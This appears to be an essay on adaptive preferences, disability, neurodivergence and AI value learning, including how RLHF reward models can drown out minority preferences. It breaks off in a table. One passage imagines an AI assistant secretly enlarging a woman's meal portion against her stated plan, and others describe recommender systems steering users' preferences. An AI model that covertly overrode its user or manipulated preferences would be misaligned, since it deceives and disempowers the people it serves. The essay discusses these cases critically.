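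Nussbaum tests a preference by comparing what it is for with a list of opportunities that everyone should have, such as health, enough food and control over one's own body. She accepts in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that the list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. To defend it, she discusses videos that the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian trade union, made to show women what they could do. She argues that nobody would call the result progress if the videos had taught women to hide indoors all day, and concludes that we approve of the women's new preferences because of their content.

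Under this test, people do not have to use every opportunity on the list. A monk can choose celibacy and still think that people should be free to have sex. But as Begon says, the test risks being circular, because Nussbaum looks for support for her list among people with reliable preferences, and a preference counts as reliable only if it fits the list.

Under Serene Khader's test, a preference may be discounted if it is incompatible with a basically good life, was formed under conditions that make such a life hard to achieve, and would probably disappear if those conditions improved. Rosa Terlazzo is stricter and trusts a preference only if it has actually survived reflection on good alternatives. A preference can pass Khader's test even if the person has never had good alternatives, but only by relying on someone's prediction that the person would keep it under better conditions.

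The tests can give different results for the same preference:

| Preference | Elster: how it formed | Nussbaum: what it is for | Khader: whether it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman eats last and least | Fails if she has come to think, without knowing why, that she needs less. Passes if she knowingly goes hungry to feed her children | Fails if she thinks women have no claim to enough food | Fails if she would take an equal share once there was plenty |
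| A wheelchair user would decline a cure | Passes if her reasons would survive learning where they came from | Passes if the basic good is getting around. Fails if it is walking | Passes if she would still decline in a town without barriers |
| A deaf parent declines a cochlear implant for a child | Covers only how the parent's view formed | Depends on whether the child will have a full language and a good education | Covers the parent's wishes, since the child has none yet on the matter |

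The woman who eats least may be reasoning well. Khader suggests that such a woman may care more about her children than herself, or expect well-fed children to look after her later. Harriet Baber goes further in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) and denies that such cases count against measuring well-being by satisfied preferences. If the woman would eat more whenever it didn't deprive her children, she already prefers more food and is badly off because she can't get it.

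The wheelchair user may also have reasons that have little to do with sour grapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that losing a disability can disrupt a life almost as much as acquiring one, which helps explain why many disabled people hesitate over a cure. Whether she passes Nussbaum's test depends on how Nussbaum's list is worded. Early versions included use of the five senses, which no blind or deaf person could have. Since about 2000, Nussbaum has written only of using the senses, which blind and deaf people can do. Khader's test has a similar weakness, because someone has to define "better conditions". If the definition includes being able to walk, the test assumes that walking is better.

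### Choosing for a child

The deaf parent is deciding for someone else, which none of the three tests was designed for. Her view that deaf people can live well may pass all of them, and she knows far more about living as a deaf person than a hearing doctor does. But she can't know from her own experience which losses her daughter would mind. She may not miss the music that her daughter might have loved. Waiting until the girl can choose isn't neutral either, because implants work best when children get them in their first few years.

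Begon focuses on what the child will be able to do. She thinks justice does not require that anyone be able to hear music, as long as they have other ways to enjoy beauty. It does require an education, and she warns that schools can harm deaf children by teaching them to lip-read and speak at the expense of sign language and everything else. If society removed every barrier that deaf people face, she thinks nobody would be entitled to an implant. But she admits that in practice it may be easier to provide implants than to expect everyone to learn to sign. So the parent's decision is easier to defend in a town with a good signing school than in one without.

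### Barnes's reply

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, began a reply that she developed further in *The Minority Body*. It is aimed mainly at Nussbaum's test, and it has four steps:

1. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive only if the person has come to prefer something worse.
2. Anyone who calls a disabled woman's preference for her own life adaptive must therefore already believe that disability makes life worse.
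3. Whether disability makes life worse is the question in dispute, and her testimony is part of the evidence.
4. The label therefore gives no reason to set her testimony aside. A critic needs independent evidence that disability is bad for her.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it does not refute Elster's test. A critic can apply the test without taking a position on whether disability is bad, by saying that a woman's preference formed without her noticing, as a way of coping. Barnes replies that this explanation would prove too much, because people could equally say that gay people prefer being gay only because they have adapted to it.

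Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, finds that answer less convincing than it looks. A sceptic who sees nothing wrong with being gay has no reason to apply the explanation to gay people. She will use it only where she thinks there is something to explain away. Marsh adds that Barnes's case for trusting minorities, which rests on how often others have misjudged them, can also prove too much. He imagines hermits who have neither the ability nor the desire to enjoy other people's company. Many of us think they are missing something, but they could make the same argument about how often majorities have been wrong.

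Marsh also distinguishes between claims that sceptics tend to conflate. A woman deaf from birth is an excellent authority on whether she values being deaf, but a weaker one on whether she would have been less happy as a hearing person, because she has never experienced hearing. Marsh says he doesn't really know whether he would have been happier as a lawyer in Australia than as a philosopher in Minnesota.

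### The same test for everyone

Hearing people's preferences also adapt to their options, so their claim that they would be less happy deaf is open to the same doubt. A man who grew up among hearing people and loves the music of his childhood has never weighed it against life in a signing community. Marsh thinks that people who distrust disabled people's contentment because humans adapt must also distrust their own, since they adapt too. He points out that people are not clearly much happier than they were a century ago, although they live longer and are far richer, so everyone's sense of how well life is going may be unreliable.

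Doubting only disabled people's reports is a form of epistemic injustice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing Joseph Stramondo. It also reduces their weight in an alignment target. Suppose a developer surveys 100 people, ten of them disabled, and a test marks 30% of each group's preferences as adaptive. If the developer applies the test only to the disabled people, seven of their answers remain out of 97, and their share falls from 10% to 7.2%. If the test is applied to everyone, seven remain out of 70, and their share stays at 10%.

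Applying a test to everyone also helps show whether it is useful. Elster's original version would discount so many ordinary preferences that little would be left to align a system with. Khader's would discount fewer, but it would require typical people to consider unfamiliar conditions too, such as a town where everyone uses sign language.

### Would this protect preferences formed under oppression?

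The most serious objection to Barnes is that the widows in Sen's survey could make the same argument. Calling their contentment adaptive assumes their health was bad, but they said it was fine. Begon warns that if we take such statements at face value, injustice can go unnoticed because nobody complains.

Barnes can answer that there is independent evidence in the widows' case, since a doctor can weigh a malnourished woman and treat her for anaemia without asking whether she is satisfied. The evidence on disability is more mixed, with lasting losses of satisfaction in some conditions and little or none in others. Her demand for evidence therefore protects a preference formed under hardship only when the critic has nothing but intuition to go on.

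Barnes has more trouble saying which preferences are unreliable. In 2009 she proposed trusting those that come from facts about who a person is, such as her sex or her disability, and distrusting those that come from social wrongs such as abuse. But much of what limits deaf people is social, so a deaf man's preferences may come from both. In *The Minority Body* she suggests looking for a clear mismatch between a preference and the rest of a person's life, such as constant anxiety and fear. This test fits the case of a battered wife who says she wants to stay. Begon objects that milder sexism may cause a woman no anxiety, and that people often feel anxious about things they do want.

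Terlazzo thinks a useful account must explain which preferences deserve society's suspicion, and leave out those that have nothing to do with oppression. To address this, Begon divides the concept of adaptive preference in two. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what is good for the person, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are owed. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he would be better off with the grapes but nobody owes him any. If a widow goes hungry for her children's sake, her preference may be only justice adaptive. She knows what is best for her in a terrible situation, but the fact that she accepts hunger doesn't show that widows need less food.

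This distinction is useful to anyone who builds systems that learn from choices. Begon describes a disabled person who decides against university because the universities are inaccessible and unwelcoming. The decision is rational, but the person would prefer to attend an accessible university. A system that saw only the decision might infer that disabled people don't want degrees, and a government that relied on that inference would see no reason to build ramps. Asking what the person would want if the building were accessible would correct the mistake. But the question would not help with someone who has come to believe that university is "not for people like us", because they would give the same answer either way.

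Begon's own test for justice-adaptive preferences is whether people have had the opportunity they reject. They don't have to value it, which avoids Nussbaum's circle. Most deaf people and wheelchair users pass, because in her view they can use their senses and get around, though differently from others. But someone with complete paralysis or constant pain can never try the alternative. If a paralysed man said that mobility was inessential to a good life, Begon would not let his view remove mobility from the list of what everyone is owed. That seems right for other people's entitlements. It would be a mistake to discount his view in decisions about his own care, and she does not. He may have come to prefer reading and conversation so thoroughly that regaining movement would not make him better off.

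### Doubting a preference and overriding it

Critics and defenders of the label often argue about different things, because it can be used either to doubt that a preference shows what is good for someone or to override the preference and give her something else. Doubting the preference requires only some reason to think she may be mistaken, but overriding it also requires confidence about what would be better and a right to impose it.

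Most philosophers who use the label do not advocate force. Begon says that capability theorists, who judge justice by what people are able to do, would give the hungry woman the means to eat properly without making her eat. Khader wants public institutions to intervene by deliberating with people. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes her aim as helping them achieve their own deeply held desires to flourish, without denying their agency. Suppose the woman asks an AI assistant to plan the family's meals and give her the smallest portions. The assistant could tell her that the plan would leave her short of iron and ask whether there is a way to stretch the food further. If it secretly enlarged her share, it would override her choice, and one of her children might go without.

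How to respond to a woman who eats too little depends on what has adapted to her hardship. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes replacing the word "preferences" with beliefs, choices, desires and values. If she believes that women need less iron than men, correct information will help. If she chooses small portions because there isn't enough food, she needs more food rather than advice. If she values sacrifice for her children, that value may not need correcting.

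It can also be too late to override an adaptive preference. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and good from another, because some experiences change people so much that different things become good for them. For example, a dancer who loses the use of her legs might come to love composing. Before the injury she would have thought it a poor substitute, and she may have been right. Ten years later, a system that kept steering her back towards dance would be serving interests she no longer has.

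### Preferences that AI systems help to form

Hardship is not the only influence that can change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that AI systems also shape the preferences they are supposed to satisfy, for instance when a video site turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. A system that learns from its users' behaviour may then be learning its own influence. They would not forbid such influence, which they think is unavoidable, but would limit it in five ways:

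- The system should not deepen conflicts between a person's immediate wants and her lasting commitments.
- Looking back at the end, she should approve of how things went.
- It may shift her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not worsen factual errors that affect what she wants.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on shifts has a simple formula. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time *t*, between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would have under a baseline, such as no intervention. Then Kanwal and Tran require that:

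Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time *t*

Here B is a total budget for influence and δ is the largest gap allowed at any time. Suppose a woman's appetite for long articles would stay at 6 out of 10 without a recommender system, but with one it would be 6, 5, 4 and 3 over four weeks. The gaps are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. A budget of 4 and a maximum gap of 2 would each rule the system out.

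The paper is a proposal without experiments, and it leaves others to settle the budget, the baseline and how to measure preferences. The requirement that people approve afterwards is the weakest on its own, because it uses the preferences they end up with. The fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, would approve too. A system that changed someone thoroughly enough could always win her approval, so the other limits have to prevent that.

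Elster's original test could easily miss this kind of influence, because a recommender usually adds options. Colburn's version works better here. A man who has grown hostile to his neighbours might drop the hostility if he learned that an app had shown him angry posts to keep him scrolling. To find that out, he would need the company's records of what it showed him and why, because he couldn't learn it by examining himself.

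Nussbaum's test would detect some harms, such as a chatbot gradually replacing all of a user's friends, but it would miss a system that changed which party he votes for, because voting for either party is compatible with every item on her list.

Khader's test is the closest to one researchers can run, because they can take the system away. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher well-being. A comparison like this can reveal an influence that no participant noticed, but it works for groups and can't identify whose preferences changed. It also doesn't establish that the change was bad, so someone still has to judge whether life without the system counts as better conditions. The best approach is probably to find the influence through experiments, then tell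 users about it and see what they still want.

Hardship and AI influence can also act together. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair lives in a town without accessible buses. He talks to an AI companion every evening and comes to say he prefers it to going out. The companion learns this and stops mentioning concerts. He would have stayed at home without it, so his preferences have hardly moved from the no-intervention baseline, and the system stays within its budget. Kanwal and Tran concede that this baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences already reflect discrimination or other structural harm. The developer could instead compare him with a man in a town with accessible buses, and the gap might be large. But to choose that baseline, the developer must first decide that the inaccessible buses are part of the problem.

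## Autism, ADHD and the line between a different value and a mistake

An AI system that learns from people's choices can misjudge what they want even when neither hardship nor the system itself has changed it. People forget things, panic and miscalculate, so they don't always choose what they want. The system has to infer from each choice what the person was aiming for and how she may have fallen short of it. If her aim is unusual, the system may treat a choice that serves it as a mistake.

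### Separating wants from errors

A value learner, meaning a system that infers what people want from what they do, usually assumes that people choose better options more often, but with some random error. If an option *a* is worth u(*a*) to someone, the probability that she chooses it is:

P(*a*) = e^(βu(*a*)) / (the sum of e^(βu(*b*)) over every available option *b*)

Here β measures how reliably she picks what she values most. When β is 0, she chooses at random. If tea is worth 1 unit more to her than coffee, she orders tea 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

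The learner uses the formula in reverse. If she orders tea 95% of the time, it infers that tea is worth 3 units more to her when it assumes β is 1, but only 1 unit more when it assumes β is 3. A learner that takes β from other people will therefore overestimate how much an unusually consistent person cares.

The formula also treats errors as random, and many are not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. They prove that any set of wants fits any behaviour if the learner can choose the planner freely. Suppose a man eats cake every afternoon. He could love cake and choose well, hate cake and always do the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing and eat from habit,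 and his behaviour would be the same. Watching him for longer won't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner can predict everything he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem. The three accounts of the cake are about as simple as an explanation can be, while a realistic account of human wants and biases is complicated. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic account produces a second account that is about as simple as the first but wrong about everything the person wants.

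The learner therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan that it cannot get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people rarely do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions. This agreement is less reassuring when the person being judged is autistic, because the people judging her may all be making the same mistake.

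### Declining a party

Suppose an autistic woman is about to decline an invitation to a colleague's party. If she prefers a quiet evening, an AI assistant should help her decline politely. If she wants to see her colleagues but finds loud music painful, it could help her ask the host for a room without music. If she wants to go but feels too anxious, it could suggest arriving with a friend. Her choice is the same in all three cases, but help that suits her in one would annoy her or leave her lonely in another.

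A learner that has learned mostly from typical people may at first guess wrong about someone who is different. Suppose 95% of the people it learned from like parties and decline 20% of invitations because they are tired or busy. The other 5% prefer quiet and decline 90%. After one person declines once, the learner puts the chance that they prefer quiet at only 19%, so it treats the refusal as random error and keeps suggesting parties. After three refusals the chance rises to 83%, so repeated observation corrects the mistake.

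More observations would not correct a mistake about a lasting obstacle. Suppose the developer improves the model by adding people who would like to go to parties but whose anxiety stops them 90% of the time, and these people are twice as common in the data as people who prefer quiet. Both groups now decline equally often, so the odds that the woman is anxious stay at two to one whether she declines one party or a hundred. The system will keep treating her as anxious because anxiety is more common than a preference for quiet among other people in the data.

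Other kinds of evidence could tell the explanations apart:

| What happens | She prefers quiet | Loud music stops her | Anxiety stops her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host turns the music off | She still declines | She goes | She probably still declines |
| A close friend offers to go with her | She still declines | She still declines | She may well go |
| She thinks about it the next day | She is glad she stayed at home | She wishes the party had been quieter | She feels relieved at first, then regrets it |

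The assistant could also ask her, but her answer is behaviour too, and interpreting it takes assumptions. Many autistic people hide their autistic traits to fit in, which researchers call masking, so she might say she would have loved to come even if that isn't true. Treating lasting regret as a sign of error is also a normative assumption, though most people would accept it.

### Refusing tainted money

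Researchers face the same difficulty when they interpret autistic people's moral choices. *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Hu, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Brazil with 20 autistic people aged 14 to 24 and 28 non-autistic people of about the same age. Each participant received 256 offers. In half of them, participants could give up 1 to 8 reais so that a children's charity would receive 4 to 32. In the other half, they could earn 1 to 8 reais, but a group that wanted to clear the streets by killing stray cats and dogs would also receive 4 to 32. An observer watched half the choices.

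The autistic participants refused more than 85% of the offers that helped the bad cause, significantly more than the non-autistic participants did. Most of the difference came from choices made in private. The non-autistic participants behaved slightly better when someone was watching, while the autistic participants behaved about the same either way. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave to the charity.

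The size of the difference is very uncertain. In private, the odds of refusing were 64 times as high for autistic participants, but the margin of error runs from about 3 times to more than 1,000 times. The stakes were also low, since 8 reais was worth about $1.60.

Hu and colleagues used the noisy-choice formula to estimate how much each payment counted. On average, participants' own earnings counted slightly in favour of accepting a bad offer in the non-autistic group and against it in the autistic group. The researchers suggest that autistic participants followed a rule against serving a bad cause because they judged the consequences more severely, and describe them as "more inflexible when following a moral rule". They doubt that the refusals came from a general tendency to repeat the same response, because the same people accepted only about 60% of the charity offers and so were choosing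 flexibly there.

An autistic writer objected to the paper in NeuroClastic's *Autistic people care too much, research says*. She quotes an early version as saying that autistic people "suffer an undue concern" about ill-gotten gains (the published version says "increased concern"). She argues that the non-autistic participants may have been the ones who were wrong, because they underestimated the harm and put their own gain above their principles.

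The participants' ratings of the bad cause give her some support. On a scale from 0 to 10, the autistic group rated their liking for it at 0.0 and the non-autistic group at 0.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups strongly disliked the cause, but the non-autistic participants were more willing to take its money when nobody was watching. If either group failed to act on its values, it was arguably the non-autistic one. A value learner that took typical behaviour as its standard would instead conclude that the autistic group had failed to.

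The ratings do not settle the dispute, since people can dislike a cause equally and still disagree about whether a few reais make it worth helping. Al Attar and Worthington report in *Moral Distress and Moral Injury in the Context of Autism* that clinicians often see autistic people who have a strong need for rules and find violations very distressing. Some participants may therefore have refused the money to avoid distress, which would still be reasonable. Researchers could distinguish a rigid rule from concern for animals by asking whether participants would take the money if it let them save more animals than the group would kill. Someone who cared about the animals probably would, and someone who followed the rule rigidly would not.

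### Errors that autistic people may make less often

Value learners can allow for known human biases, but some of these biases may be weaker in autistic people. One is the framing effect, in which rewording an option changes what people choose. In a typical experiment, participants imagine receiving €100 and choose between a gamble and a sure result. The researchers describe the sure result either as keeping €25 or as losing €75. Most people gamble more often when it is described as a loss.

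In 2008, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found a smaller framing effect in autistic adults than in non-autistic adults. *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* (2016) replicated this, even when the comparison group had as much trouble identifying their own emotions as the autistic group did. *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* (Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues, 2024) replicated it again with 27 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults. The non-autistic group gambled on 53% of trials when the sure option was worded as a loss and on 29% when it was worded as a gain. The autistic group gambled on 36% and 31%, respectively.

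Other studies give less support. In *Executive function in high-functioning autism* (2018), the difference in framing effect between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2015), in *Extending decision making competence to special populations*, expected a smaller effect in 15 autistic students but did not find one. The evidence leans towards a smaller framing effect in autistic people, but all these studies are small.

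*People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* (Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark, 2017) reports a larger test of a related bias. In it, 90 autistic and 212 non-autistic adults chose between products such as two USB drives, one with more storage and one that would last longer. A third drive, slightly worse than one of the two in both respects, served as a decoy. People seldom choose the decoy, but it makes the drive it resembles more attractive. Each participant saw ten pairs of products twice, with a different decoy each time.

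The autistic group stuck to the same product more often, by 0.60 standard deviations. In a second study, people from the general population with many autistic traits were also more consistent than people with few, by 0.31 standard deviations. Part of the first difference may come from how Farmer and colleagues recruited people. The non-autistic participants came from a market-research company, and about 16% of them failed the attention checks, compared with 3% of the autistic participants. Autistic people were still more consistent after the researchers excluded everyone who failed and adjusted for cognitive ability. But the remaining non-autistic participants may still have been paying less attention than the autistic participants.

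These findings are more about how people choose than what they value. If they are right, a system that corrected everyone for the typical framing effect would end up with a less accurate picture of many autistic users. In the experiment by Molins and colleagues, the wording changed the non-autistic group's gambling by about 25 percentage points and the autistic group's by 5. A correction that suited the first group would be about 20 points too large for the second.

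### Moral values and generosity

In *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire to ask 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity matter to right and wrong. The two groups gave care the same importance. Autistic women scored higher than non-autistic women on fairness and lower on loyalty and authority, but the differences were fairly small. Autistic men did not differ significantly from non-autistic men on any of the five concerns. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that autistic people in general score lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

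Studies of young people have found something different. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* cites research in which autistic youth emphasised authority and rules more than their peers did, and abstract principles such as justice less. The difference may come from age or from how the questions were asked, since justifying a judgement aloud is a different task from ticking a box.

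People can also reach the same judgement by different routes. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, asked autistic adults whether they would personally harm someone to produce a better outcome overall. Their answers looked typical on average. But those with more autistic traits were less willing to do harm, because demanding social situations distressed them more. Those with more alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own emotions, were more willing, because they felt less concern for the victim. Alexithymia is common among autistic people, and in this group the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. A developer who looked only at the average could misjudge many individuals.

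The best evidence that autistic and non-autistic people differ in what they choose to do for others concerns strangers. Two earlier studies found that autistic adults gave more than non-autistic adults did to people they were not close to. But the generous option in those studies was always the same equal split, so anyone who liked to repeat an answer would have looked generous. *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* (Forbes, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by making all the options different. In that study, 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults divided real money between themselves and six people, ranging from the person they felt closest to outside their household to a complete stranger.

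Forbes and colleagues turned each person's choices into an angle, which is larger when the other person receives more relative to the chooser. For the closest person, the autistic and non-autistic groups both averaged about 40°. For an acquaintance whose name they could not remember, the autistic group averaged 20° and the non-autistic group 8°. For every 100 units the chooser gained above a baseline of 50, the acquaintance therefore gained about 37 above it in the autistic group and 14 in the non-autistic group. The groups were equally likely to repeat their choices, so repetition does not explain the result.

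Studies found the same result in three samples of adults, from Japan, Germany and Britain. One study of adolescents and young adults instead found that autistic participants were less generous to people close to them. Forbes and colleagues suspect that autistic adults apply fairness norms more consistently. If so, the two groups may hold the same value, and non-autistic people may depart from it more often with strangers.

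### Waiting for a reward with ADHD

Many studies have found that people with ADHD, on average, discount delayed rewards more steeply than others. Psychologists often use the formula V = A / (1 + *k*D), where V is what the delayed reward is worth to someone now, A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and *k* is how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose two men can each have £60 today or £100 in 30 days. For one, *k* is 0.01 per day, so the £100 is worth about £77 to him now and he waits. For the other, who has ADHD, *k* is 0.05, so the £100 is worth only £40 to him now and he takes the £60. A value learner could conclude that he cares less about the future, or that he wants the £100 and is too impulsive to wait for it.

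Suppose he faces the same choice 60 days ahead, between £60 in 60 days and £100 in 90 days. The formula values these at £15 and £18, so he plans to wait for the £100. When the sixtieth day comes, he takes the £60. He has changed his mind without learning anything new, which suggests that at least one of his choices is a mistake but doesn't show which. If he asks a friend to keep the £60 out of his reach, that is better evidence that he regards the impatient choice as the mistake.

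He may also have reasons that the formula leaves out, such as disliking the wait or expecting to forget to collect the money. An assistant could set a reminder if he expects to forget, but that would do nothing for a man who simply wanted £60 today. Armstrong and Mindermann describe programs that estimate a person's discounting and preferences together, but a programmer first has to specify what kinds of bias to look for.

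### The double empathy problem

Even people who know what they want may express it in ways that others misread. Researchers have usually blamed autistic people for such misunderstandings. Reynolds, Benders and Verhagen (2026), in *Comparing to a neurotypical norm is normal*, reviewed 249 articles from 2023 on autistic people's language and communication. Among studies that predicted how autistic and non-autistic people would compare, 60% expected autistic people to do worse and 4% expected them to do better.

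In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed instead that the misunderstanding runs both ways, and he called this the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes a later definition of it as "a breakdown in mutual understanding" that is more likely between people of very different dispositions. For example, an autistic man may give a blunt answer to be helpful, but his colleague may think he is being rude. The colleague may then drop a hint that the man does not notice. Milton based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a limited number of interviews, so it needed testing.

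An early experiment seemed to confirm it. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 people pass a story along chains, as in the children's game of telephone. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost details faster. People in mixed chains also reported less rapport.

When the same group repeated the experiment with 311 people at three universities, the main result did not replicate. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, found no significant difference between autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains. For a fictional story, the data were about 8 times as probable if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and for a factual passage they were 125 times as probable. Autistic chains did lose details of the fictional story somewhat faster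 than non-autistic chains, which was one small sign of an autistic disadvantage.

People who passed on the information reported the most rapport in non-autistic chains, and little more in autistic chains than in mixed ones. Telling participants whether the others in their chain were autistic raised rapport slightly, but the effect was clearly significant only for listeners.

The null result counts against the claim that mixed pairs pass on information less accurately, but it counts equally against the view that autistic people communicate badly with everyone. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the new sample was more varied in age, gender and ethnicity, which may have hidden the effect of autism, and that its younger participants may have masked more. Retelling a passage is also easier than an ordinary conversation, in which people have to guess what others feel or want.

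Research on those guesses gives Milton partial support. *Do you feel me?* reports that non-autistic people had more trouble recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than in photographs of non-autistic ones. But autistic people had just as much trouble with the autistic faces, which suggests that some autistic expressions are difficult for everyone to read. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students watched recorded conversations and tended to rate non-autistic people most favourably.

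People also adapt their language to those they talk to. Fletcher, Culbertson and Rabagliati (2025), in *Neuro-identity mixing impacts linguistic accommodation and regularisation*, tested whether autistic and non-autistic people do this less with each other. They taught 160 people a small invented language, then had them play a game with a computer program that posed as another player. Some participants read that their partner was autistic, and others read only about the partner's hobbies and pets. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that autistic and non-autistic participants both adapted less to a partner unlike themselves, but by their estimates, nearly all of the drop during the game was among the autistic participants.

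*Neurodiversity and language evolution* (Fletcher, 2025) reports a follow-up that included people with ADHD. Autistic people adapted most to autistic partners, less to partners with ADHD and least to partners who mentioned neither. People with ADHD did not adapt more to others with ADHD. So people do not always adapt more to those who have the same kind of mind.

### Different values, means or expression

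The evidence that autistic people have different values is weaker than the evidence that they choose and express their values differently. On questionnaires, autistic and non-autistic adults report caring about much the same things. Autistic adults seem to treat strangers more generously, but they may be applying a common norm of fairness more consistently. The participants who refused the tainted money may have cared more about the animals or less about their own profit. In ADHD, steeper discounting of delayed rewards is well established, but it could reflect impatience, dislike of waiting or a realistic expectation of forgetting.

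Studies of framing and decoys give better evidence that autistic people choose differently, although the framing studies are small. There is also reasonable evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people's feelings, but not that communication between the two groups is always worse than communication within each group.

These are all differences between averages, and autistic people vary widely. The gap in generosity towards a half-forgotten acquaintance was one of the largest, at 0.78 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, they still overlap by about 70%. If someone met one autistic and one non-autistic person and guessed that the autistic one was more generous, they would be right about 71% of the time. For consistency of choice, the overlap is about 76% and the equivalent guess would be right about 66% of the time. A diagnosis is therefore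 a reason for a system to consider more explanations of what someone does, but it isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The samples also leave out many autistic people. Forbes and colleagues note that every study of how autistic people's generosity changes with social distance has tested people in rich countries who can speak and need relatively little support. Crompton and colleagues tested only people who could retell a story aloud, and their average IQ was high. The generosity studies cannot show whether autistic people who do not speak would also be unusually generous to strangers, and an AI system would have even less evidence for distinguishing what those people want from the mistakes they make.

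## What training on pooled feedback does to a minority's values

A system has to study a woman individually to find out whether she declines parties because she likes quiet or because she is anxious. Most chatbot developers instead pool many people's comparisons of chatbot responses and treat them as the choices of one slightly inconsistent person. Pooling loses much of the information about how strongly people feel, and the next stage of training can make the chatbot give the answer a modest majority prefers almost every time.

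### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Then the model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to suggest a drink, with coffee as one answer and tea as the other. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that raters tend to pick. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had before this step. Without the penalty, the model can learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates.

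Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the noisy-choice formula from value learning applied to two options. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. The reward model learns to score A 1 point above B if A wins 73% of the comparisons, and 3 points above B if A wins 95%.

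### What happens to the ten with migraines

In the earlier office lobby example, ninety people would each gain 1 unit from a scent (option A), and ten would each lose 12 because it gives them migraines. If a company used these hundred people as raters to train a chatbot that advises landlords, each of the ninety would choose A about 73% of the time. Each of the ten would almost always choose B, picking A about six times in a million. If everyone made the same number of comparisons, A would win about 66% of them (0.9 × 73%).

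The reward model therefore scores the scented lobby about 0.65 points above the unscented one, while the true average difference is −0.3 units per person. The model has learned the wrong sign, even though every rater was honest and the company could collect unlimited comparisons.

The error arises because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens. Once someone picks B nearly every time, she has no way to show that she minds even more:

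| Loss to each of the ten | Total effect of the scent | Comparisons A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | +60 | 66.3% |
| 12 units | −30 | 65.8% |
| 100 units | −910 | 65.8% |

The ten can't lower A's share any further, however bad the migraines get. People who mind this much would need to make up about 32% of the raters to change the result. If the company added up utilities instead, 8% would be enough.

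The ten would do better if everyone chose more erratically. If each person's choices reflected their utilities only a tenth as reliably, the ninety would choose the scent 52.5% of the time and the ten would choose it 23% of the time. A would win 49.6% of the comparisons, so the reward model would correctly prefer B. This happens because the curve is almost straight near its middle, so pooling choices there is nearly the same as adding up utilities.

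### Borda count

With more than two options, the result also depends on what else the raters compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others, assuming raters see every pair equally often.

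For example, suppose a chatbot has three ways of explaining how to get a refund: a playful answer, a plain one and one in legal language. Sixty raters prefer them in that order. The other forty find jokes confusing, so they rank the plain answer first, the legal one second and the playful one last. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the results are:

| Answer | Against playful | Against plain | Against legal | Average |
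|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
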